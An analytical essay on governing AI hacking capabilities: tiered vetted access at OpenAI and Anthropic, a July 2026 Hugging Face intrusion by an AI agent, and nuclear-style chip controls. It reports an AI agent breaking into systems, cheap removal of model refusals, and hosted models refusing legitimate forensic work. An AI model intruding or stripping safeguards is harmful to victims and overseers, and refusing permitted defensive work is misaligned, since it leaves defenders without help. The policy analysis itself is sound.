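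Transparency does much less to stop people who use a model to harm others. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues that the comparison with open-source software doesn't address security experts' main concern, deliberate misuse. Thousands of volunteers may make a model more reliable, but they can't stop one person from removing its refusals. Nobel and colleagues say this removal could cost less than $200 even in 2024. Wroe also notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made an exception for biological threats when he argued for spreading powerful AI widely. Wroe thinks a strategy that needs an exception for the worst danger may not be reliable for hacking either.

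The best reply for the letter's signatories is about access more than transparency. Attackers will use advanced AI whatever American companies do, so defenders need models of similar ability, including those who can't send confidential data to a hosting company or get its approval. In Anthropic's response to the letter, Dario Amodei accepts that open weights give customers more control, but thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

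Opponents can also argue that defenders and independent testers don't need the weights to be public. A developer could give them a hosted model with fewer restrictions, or let them examine the weights under supervision, and still monitor how they use the model. But the developer has to recognise defenders and let them do work that looks a lot like an attack, which American models failed to do after the break-in at Hugging Face.

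## Vetted access to models with hacking skills

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can let some customers do more with it than others. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compared this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms.

Shevlane thought publishing only part of a model was a poor way to prevent misuse. Microsoft researchers had tried it with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Anyone who found substitute code online could use the whole chatbot, and everyone else couldn't use it at all.

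Shevlane instead wanted developers to host their models and enforce rules, which he calls use controls, about who may use them and for what. These rules fail if users can retrain the model or build their own version, so the developer also has to prevent that. His main early example was OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI let customers use it to extract keywords, banned them from producing spam, and judged other uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Laboratories that make DNA to order similarly screen for orders that could help someone build a biological weapon.

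### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, partly because its restrictions were hindering honest security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might want to fix the flaws, while a criminal with a copy of someone else's code might want to exploit them. OpenAI decided to check who was making the request because both would use the same words.

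The programme is now called Daybreak. An individual applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the right person is signing in. Password logins stop working on the account, which makes sense because criminals would have good reason to steal an approved one. The applicant must then verify their identity. OpenAI also considers the intended work, the risks, and how much the applicant could do for security more widely. Organisations go through a separate review and may have to describe their security work. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

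Approved users can work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers. The extra permissions are off by default, so an administrator has to enable them for particular staff or projects.

There are three levels of access. The last column of the table, taken from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), shows the share of requests that models completed in an internal test of advanced hacking tasks, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

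| Level | Who can apply | Typical work | Advanced requests completed, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Reviewing and repairing code | 1.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, checking repairs | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Penetration testing, building exploits | 95.0% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |

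Blue makes almost no difference on these tasks, but it helps with more ordinary ones. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how three earlier access levels handled a published flaw in React. The standard model refused to write an exploit. The model for vetted defenders wrote one, along with a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a small group could use, agreed to do that too.

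A model usually can't tell whether the user has permission to attack a particular website. OpenAI therefore also relies on monitoring and on the user's legal promise to do only authorised work. A dishonest employee of an approved company could still misuse the model for a while, but OpenAI would know whose account it was.

By late 2026, OpenAI had added GPT-6 Cyber, which even Red organisations need separate approval to use. OpenAI's strongest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users, so an independent researcher who wants fewer refusals has to use a weaker model such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI says it is working on giving Blue users reduced refusals on Astra, the first of these stronger models.

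### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, its effort to secure the world's most important software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 more from more than fifteen countries in June, each of which had to meet its security requirements. SecurityWeek reports that later expansion, alongside US government partners, focused on organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

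In early June, CyberScoop reported that Anthropic would not release models of this class to the public because it lacked strong enough safeguards, but the company released one within about a week. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains that the public version, Claude Fable 5, blocks some high-risk hacking and biology requests and passes them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which lacks some of those restrictions. Anthropic temporarily suspended both models in June because of a US government order, but kept this arrangement for later versions.

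Security teams no longer have to be Glasswing partners to get a Mythos model. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted defenders fewer restrictions, at first covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Teams can now apply through it for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and life scientists have a separate programme. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

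The two companies' systems have grown more alike. Anthropic started with selected partners and then opened applications, while OpenAI started with applications and then added more exclusive levels. The systems' sizes are hard to compare because OpenAI didn't disclose in its February, May or August announcements how many people it had approved.

Both companies have also tried to help defenders who might struggle to get or use these models on their own. Anthropic is building Mythos 5 into security tools that defenders already use, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. This could help a hospital that has nobody to apply for access or run the model. OpenAI offered $10 million in credits in February. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services, according to its *Daybreak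 for Frontline Defenders*.

### Why finding flaws outruns repair

By early June, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber itself and reports finding over 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, any of which could help an attacker gain more control of a machine. These are the companies' own counts, and they give little indication of how many flaws have been fixed.

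Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. CyberScoop reports that three security groups (the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP) warned in a joint report that attackers using AI would probably overwhelm many organisations in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

A company can speed up the search for flaws by running more copies of a model. But coordinated disclosure still requires people to check each flaw, make sure nobody has already reported it, fix it and install the update. Much of this work falls on a few people who know the program well, many of them volunteers.

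The backlog can grow quickly:

change in backlog = valid flaws reported − flaws repaired

Suppose a project receives 40 valid reports a month and can repair 10. After a year it will have 360 unrepaired flaws. If AI tools double its repairs to 20 a month, it will still have 240. Maintainers can repair the most dangerous flaws first, so users may be safer than these totals suggest. But giving more people a model that finds flaws won't help such a project unless someone also helps with the repairs.

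There is some evidence that AI can speed up repairs. CyberScoop reports that people used Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code and suggesting fixes, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The tool ran on Opus 4.8, which was available to the public, so that work didn't require the most restricted model. Repairs are probably also faster when companies fix their own code and don't have to wait for an outside maintainer. Anthropic is also funding repairs to open-source software, including methods that could block whole classes of attack.

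Defenders have limited time to catch up. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* reports that when Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, after a two-week delay for safety work, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on one test of building exploits. Early access gave partners a real advantage, but only for the flaws they repaired in that time.

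### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its monitoring, which uses language models to pick out suspicious activity. Its security team then had to work out what the attacker had done from a record of more than 17,000 events.

The team wanted AI agents to reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and other credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried hosted models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini,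 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

Hugging Face ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. The attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left its systems. The company advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, though it says it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

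Approval before the attack would probably have prevented many of the refusals. OpenAI's programme already covered malware analysis in May, and Blue now also covers responding to break-ins. Faster vetting during the attack would have helped less, because even a two-day review, quick for a careful check of an organisation, is too slow for work that takes a few hours. Approved users can still have requests blocked, and OpenAI tells them to contact support with the details, but a victim in the middle of an attack needs someone who can lift the block within minutes.

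Faster approval also wouldn't have solved the problem of confidentiality. A provider has to receive the logs to analyse them, and it may store them. OpenAI's approval doesn't include a promise to retain no data, and Anthropic's 30-day rule for Mythos has only limited exceptions. The victim can cancel stolen passwords before sending the logs, but the logs may also contain information about customers. So I think Hugging Face's advice would hold even if vetting were instant.

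The case is weaker evidence for releasing the most powerful hacking models. The investigators needed a model that could interpret attack commands and wouldn't refuse to read them. They didn't need anything close to the best available model for building exploits. Hugging Face also had the hardware and staff to run a very large model at short notice. A small clinic would be more likely to hire a security firm, which could get approval in advance and keep an open-weight model ready for such cases.

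### Who sets the tiers

Hugging Face was not the only defender with this problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models, and OpenAI introduced Blue and Red partly in response. But the company has to decide who belongs in each new tier.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, such as being able to vet experts and control where they use a model. Its main objection is that companies set the tiers case by case, without shared standards. It asks who decides, which criteria they publish and what people can do if they are denied access. It also reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have received.

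OpenAI's current rules partly address this criticism. They list the factors that OpenAI considers, but not how much each one counts or what would be enough to qualify. One factor, the ability to strengthen security more widely, may favour well-known companies over a capable student with no reputation. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

OpenAI's rules offer much less to people it turns down. Some can try the identity check again, but support staff can't override the result or explain it. OpenAI also admits that it removed Blue access from some users because of its own technical error, then made them reapply with no guarantee of approval. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes losing access this way after having it for more than a month, then failing the new check. Another user writes in *Trusted Access for Cyber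 Failed Verification after Persona verification* that support staff repeatedly said no appeal was possible. Nobody has confirmed either user's report, but both fit OpenAI's published rules.

There is a case for some secrecy, because if OpenAI explained exactly why it had rejected a forged document, the forger would know what to change. But a second person could review the decision without revealing the details to the applicant. An honest researcher who loses access through a company's mistake should at least be able to get that review.

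The developers have tiers mainly because the same abilities help attackers and defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from the model's own behaviour, but it wants defenders to have them before attackers use similar models widely. It expects to broaden access as its ways of checking users improve. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, describe a change that supports this caution, from hacking tools that were useful mainly to people with some training to AI agents that need much less skill from their users. Asking a person to approve each step doesn't stop deliberate misuse, because a criminal can approve the attack. Vetting replaces some of the protection that the need for skill used to provide.

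Vetted access also gives Anthropic and OpenAI power over the security industry. Axios notes that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now compete on access to models too. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security tools, so a company applying for access may be a competitor. I haven't seen evidence that either has rejected an applicant for that reason, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it had.

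Shevlane anticipated this objection in 2022 and argued that the developer doesn't have to make the decisions alone. Governments or independent bodies could set the standards. He also suggested a shared platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use which functions. The platform could hear appeals and let researchers prove their identity once instead of to every company. Its appeals process would need to be good, because a mistaken rejection could shut someone out of every model it hosts.

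## How nuclear controls work and how far they fit AI

Vetted access works only while the developer keeps control of the weights, and some researchers want governments to guarantee that control for the most dangerous models. They often look to nuclear weapons as a precedent. More than 80 years after the first nuclear test, only nine countries have them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

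Governments control nuclear technology by keeping some information secret, tracking the uranium and plutonium that bombs require, and offering help with peaceful nuclear energy to countries that promise not to build weapons. Each method has its own track record and corresponds to a different part of AI.

### Keeping physics secret

Physicists started keeping nuclear secrets before any government told them to. In early 1939 they learned that a uranium atom can split when hit by a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus. The split releases energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would build one first, so he and a few colleagues asked other physicists to stop publishing on the subject.

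According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing on fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. Frédéric Joliot, the foremost nuclear physicist in France, refused, apparently because *Physical Review* had published a letter sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Publication continued for about another year. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published about fission. According to Physics Today's *Scientists with a Secret*, self-censorship became fairly complete more than a year after it was first attempted.

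The discoverers of plutonium were among those who held back their papers. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) recounts that three physicists were still discussing by letter in 1946 whether to publish them. Enrico Fermi also withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed Germany.

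In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and he wrote to warn Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. Soviet spies later learned far more. Hatz describes a study by Toby Ord, who concludes from this history that an AI project's key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, the main bomb laboratory, and that rivals would be close behind.

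Congress made nuclear secrecy a legal duty in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created "restricted data", which covers information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them and using that material to generate power, unless the government has released it. *‘Born Classified’* (Goodale, 1979) explains the unusual theory that the government doesn't have to show that an official classified the information or that anyone leaked it. A physicist can hold a state secret after working something out without seeing a government document.

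Some physicists thought this kind of secrecy was futile. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes nine young physicists who wrote a book to make that point and sent it to a publisher in early 1946. They claimed that any physicist could work out everything in it from Smyth's report and the published literature. They still ran into trouble, partly because nobody was sure what the law allowed.

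The best-known test came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued, and Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article on 9 March (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979), then issued a longer injunction later that month. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes this as one of the few times an American court has stopped a publication in advance.

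The magazine asked Warren to reconsider. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records its argument that "the secret is out" because the key concepts were already in the public domain. That September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on whether the secrecy law was constitutional. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts to Suppress* reports that the case had cost the magazine $150,000 by then.

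Secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear knowledge somewhat during the war, but it failed against spies and against Morland, a writer who read public sources carefully. Morland's readers still couldn't build a bomb because they had no plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

### Counting plutonium and uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind of atom that splits most easily. Most nuclear power stations use fuel with 3% to 5%. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20%, and weapons typically use about 90%. Raising the share of uranium-235, called enrichment, takes large, specialised plants. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a weapons maker has to separate it chemically from the used fuel. Inspectors who keep track of these materials therefore have a good chance of noticing a weapons programme.

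This is the job of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under nuclear safeguards, a government declares its nuclear material and tells the agency how its plants work. The plants measure what they hold and keep records. Inspectors then visit to count items, weigh containers, take samples and compare the results with the records, and they leave seals and cameras behind to cover the time between visits. The basic sum is the same as in a shop's stocktaking:

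material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure 88 kg, then 2 kg is unaccounted for. The cause may be measurement error or material stuck in the pipes, or someone may have taken it. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways to hide a theft, such as falsifying records, replacing fuel with dummies and borrowing material from another plant while the inspectors are there.

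Inspectors also need a threshold for how much missing material matters. The agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. It also estimates how long it would take to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming the necessary factories already exist.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
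| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

(The uranium figures count only uranium-235. At 90% enrichment, about 28 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of it.) The shorter the time, the more often inspectors need to visit. They aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of this goal in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and warned that a check of Iran's stock was overdue. The agency knew it could no longer track the material, but it couldn't force Iran to let inspectors in.

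The numbers partly reflect budgets as well as physics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that 8 kg of plutonium is not the minimum for a bomb and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. Adopting that figure would roughly double plutonium inspections, which the chronically underfunded agency could hardly afford. Critics quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* want to cut both quantities to about an eighth, or roughly 1 kg and 3 kg.

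Checking the nuclear material a country declares also can't reveal undeclared material. In the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) discovered undeclared nuclear activities, most famously in Iraq, and drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, it applied safeguards in 190 countries that year, and 137 of them had both a full safeguards agreement and the additional one. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 countries, but in another 61 it could conclude this only for declared material.

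### The bargain over peaceful use

Countries accept these inspections because they get something in return. The United States first proposed a much more radical arrangement, the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and run every dangerous nuclear activity itself. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

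In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered a different deal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. The United States would share nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming, and an international agency would make sure it was used peacefully. The proposal led to the creation of the IAEA. It also spread reactors and training around the world, with mixed results. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

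The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the deal into law. It recognises five nuclear powers, and the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires those other members to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. It also forbids any member to supply them with nuclear material or specialised equipment unless the same safeguards apply. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge where they can. The five nuclear powers also promise to pursue disarmament, but many other members think the five have neglected that promise.

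*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this division of labour for AI, with a treaty to set the rules and a technical agency to check that countries follow them. But Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers agreed to the nuclear treaty only once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Even then, India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea left.

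### Why stocktaking fails for weights

These three controls have rough counterparts in AI:

| Nuclear control | Counterpart in AI | What is similar | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about bomb design | Secrecy about research and weights | Nobody can take back what others have published | Weights need only computers, while a bomb design needs rare material |
| Accounting for uranium and plutonium | Accounting for advanced chips | Few companies can make them, and inspectors can count them | Chips give off no radiation, and most do ordinary civilian work |
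| Help with peaceful nuclear energy | Access to chips, models and training | Countries get something for accepting checks | Anyone can already download capable models without promising anything |

Research ideas and model weights need different kinds of secrecy, and weights are easier to protect as long as the developer hasn't published them. A researcher can carry an idea for training a model to a new employer, and someone else may think of it independently. Nobody can memorise a trillion weights or work them out from published papers, the way Morland worked out the design of the hydrogen bomb. A competitor has to train a new model, copy the existing one's behaviour through distillation, or steal the file.

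Once someone has the file, copying it is easy. By the storage formula given earlier, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter. That is 4,000 gigabits, which a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second can send in about 67 minutes.

The original file also stays in place when it is copied, so an inspector who applied the plutonium formula would find 500 GB both before and after the theft. If every holder then sent the file to one new person every 67 minutes, there would be more than 1,000 copies after about 11 hours. A thief who steals 8 kg of plutonium leaves the plant 8 kg short and still has only 8 kg the next day.

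A developer can monitor outgoing data instead of trying to account for the weights themselves. If the machines holding the weights could send out only 1 megabit per second, the same theft would take about 46 days, giving security staff time to notice it. This is ordinary computer security, and it no longer helps once the developer publishes the weights.

Chips are more like plutonium. If someone removes eight from a data centre, an inspector with a list of serial numbers can tell which ones are missing. Most proposals for nuclear-style control of AI therefore focus on chips.

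### Treating chips like enriched uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. They expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Their non-proliferation plan is aimed at what they call rogue actors (terrorists and small pariah states), which such threats may not deter.

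Under the plan, a company that sells high-end chips would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any intended resale. Buyers with a good record might be exempt if they reported every time they moved the chips. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were there, and tamper-evident cameras would record between visits. Owners would have to prove that they had destroyed chips they declared obsolete, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

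Unlike uranium, a chip can report its location. A trusted computer sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 300 km. Several such computers can narrow down the location enough to identify the country. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that chips stop working unless they receive a new digital permit at regular intervals. They admit that these features would reduce smuggling but not end it.

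Hendrycks and colleagues propose weaker protection for weights. They want developers to be able to keep weights from terrorists and from employees who might leak them, but they consider protection against a superpower's spies implausible because it would take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the many Chinese nationals at American companies. They think publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival state, because terrorists are much more likely to use such weapons. They therefore want an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist, which would leave most open-weight models legal.

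Since 2022, the United States has required companies to get a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the government announced broader limits on how much computing power many countries could buy, then withdrew them in May. That August it let NVIDIA and AMD sell certain weaker chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, so officials evidently considered these chips less dangerous than weapons-grade uranium.

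The results so far are modest. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 despite the restrictions, and Chinese companies have since published most of the leading open-weight models. They might have done better with more chips, but nobody can measure how much better. Smuggling is also a problem. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips in about seven months (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

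Export controls also do little to stop people from running models they can already download. A criminal who wants to run GLM-5.2 needs eight H200s, which a company in a permitted country can buy or rent.

### Gomes's plan for checks in hardware

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restrictions on open weights may backfire if people have no supervised alternative. He expects them to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud companies, or suppliers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk might hardly fall. Poorer countries would lose the most. He cites the study by Lehdonvirta and co-authors, who found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries. China and the United States together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world 52.

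His evidence for this displacement is mixed. The smuggling case shows that buyers will break the law to get restricted chips. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. This supports his general point about bans, but the survey covered public chatbots used at work, not a national law against publishing certain weights. He also mentions Hugging Face's rapid growth, but open-weight models were legal while they spread there, so that growth can't show what a restriction would do.

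Gomes would let weights circulate and put the checks in the chips. One design he favours adds a small security processor inside a tamper-proof case. It could prove a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X operations" without revealing the model or its data. He proposes three rules to start with:

- Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- Models trained with about as much computing power as today's leading ones would run only on approved machines, which would prevent unauthorised copies.
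- Chips would report to an oversight body at regular intervals, and those that missed a report would lose some functions without shutting down completely.

An international agency modelled on the IAEA would check each developer's records of how much computing power it had used, how large the model was, whether the model had passed safety tests, and any limits the developer had declared on its use. Odd patterns or missing reports would lead to closer inspection. A developer that broke the rules would first have to fix the problem, and could then lose its certification. In serious cases, the agency could ask governments to cut off the developer's supply of chips. Similarly, the IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council but can't impose sanctions itself.

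Gomes recognises that a government able to switch off chips could use that power against critics or a favoured company's competitors. He therefore wants shutdowns to require approval from several parties, every decision to be logged publicly, civil society groups to have seats, and rules to expire unless governments renew them. Regional bodies such as the African Union would do some of the checking so that rich countries don't run the whole system.

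Gomes's rule for recording large training runs would miss the removal of a model's refusals, which he points out takes very little computing power. In one experiment, researchers removed the refusals from a hosted OpenAI model with ten examples and less than $0.20. His rule against unauthorised copies would do more, but it would also stop people from freely copying and running the most capable models, which is what "open weights" usually means. His plan would therefore indirectly restrict the open release of those models.

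The plan would also take years to work. Chips already in use would keep running without the new security processors. Existing methods of protecting a computation from the machine's owner mostly run on ordinary processors, and in one test GPUs were about 12 times faster than these on average. Gomes says researchers are still working on how to prove the total computing power behind a model. The plan also needs the cooperation of NVIDIA and of TSMC, which makes most of NVIDIA's advanced chips.

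### Objections to the analogy

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject non-proliferation as a policy for AI. They argue that many organisations already know how to build capable models and that training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to keep the technology scarce. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They say AI has no such bottleneck, and adversaries can match the leading models within months. A serious attempt at control, they argue, would spread from chips to open weights, then to hosted models, and perhaps to limits on where researchers may travel.

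Narayanan and Kapoor also think nuclear-style controls on AI would make society more fragile. If a few companies supply every model, one flaw can affect every user, and only those companies' staff can study the models closely. If the weights leak anyway, people who relied on the restriction will have no other defence. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather fund resilience, including repairing software, helping hospitals and schools defend themselves, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

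Supporters of chip controls can reply that a few months are worth having if defenders use them to repair software. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They call export controls on chips a modest measure, and say testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. The two sides disagree mainly about whether governments would stop at such measures. Hendrycks and colleagues set the limit at expert virology, but a government that shared their fears could restrict more.

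Other critics point out that AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Uranium has civilian uses too, but an inspector can measure its enrichment and tell reactor fuel from bomb material. The same AI chip or model can help design a medicine or plan a cyberattack. Hatz describes a proposal by Hickey to build in technical differences between permitted and restricted systems that inspectors could check. For example, some chips could be made to run models but not to join the large networks needed for training. This might help control large training projects, but it wouldn't stop someone from misusing a finished model.

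There is also no agreed dangerous quantity of chips. One possible starting point is 10^25 operations, the amount of training above which EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. The number of chips needed is then:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds of training)

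Reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations in 100 days would take about 2,900 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second (10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8,640,000 seconds)). Because training doesn't use chips up, 290 chips could do the same work in 1,000 days. If the smuggled chips in the American case cost $30,000 each, there would be about 5,300 of them. A single buyer with all of them in one place could reach the threshold in under two months.

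The threshold would also need regular changes, because better training methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations. And it would miss further training of an existing model, which more than doubled the GLM series' score on a test of building exploits. Nuclear inspectors use a figure of 8 kg of plutonium even though it is disputed, so an imperfect number can still be workable. But they don't have to keep revising it, because the physics of plutonium doesn't change.

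Detection would be harder too, because chips aren't radioactive and a suitcase can hold several. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites can easily spot undeclared data centres, which is reasonable for the largest, since they use as much electricity as a city. But the 2,900 chips in the example would need only about 4 megawatts (assuming 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment) and could be hidden in an ordinary industrial building. Hatz mentions a more hopeful study by Baker, who thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI's risks to nuclear ones but warns that treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads so easily.

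Private companies dominate AI, whereas governments built the first bombs. This difference matters less than it seems because private firms also run many nuclear power stations. The IAEA deals with them through agreements with their governments, which then make the firms comply. The bigger political difference is that governments in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. Governments today disagree much more about how dangerous AI is, and several want their own companies to beat foreign competitors.

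Secrecy gives power to those who already have the technology, and this concern is harder to answer. The five recognised nuclear powers have kept their weapons for decades while inspectors visit other countries. In AI, the companies with the most advanced models would gain if governments stopped others from publishing similar ones, and outsiders would have trouble checking claims that a model was too dangerous to release. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that secrecy in the early nuclear years damaged decision-making and trust. Making the criteria public, giving independent testers access to the models, and holding closed models to the same rules would help.

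### Which nuclear lessons carry over

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because understanding why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself instructive. The Baruch Plan, for example, shows the problem with asking rivals to accept controls that preserve one country's lead. China would have similar reasons to reject a system in which American officials decided who could run powerful chips.

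The treaty's exchange of inspections for benefits is more promising. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, would have participating countries regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and limit the chips that non-participating countries can get. Access to models alone would be a weak reward, since anyone can download one that is only a few months behind the most advanced. Few countries have many chips, so access to them would be a stronger reward. Governments that joined would want a guarantee that their chip supply wouldn't depend on the next American election.

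Material accounting could also work for large stocks of new chips, if governments expect about as much from it as they do from the IAEA. The agency aims to detect a diversion in time for other countries to respond, and doesn't claim to prevent one. A chip inspectorate might similarly notice a large secret training project, but it would have little chance of catching a gang running a downloaded model on eight GPUs.

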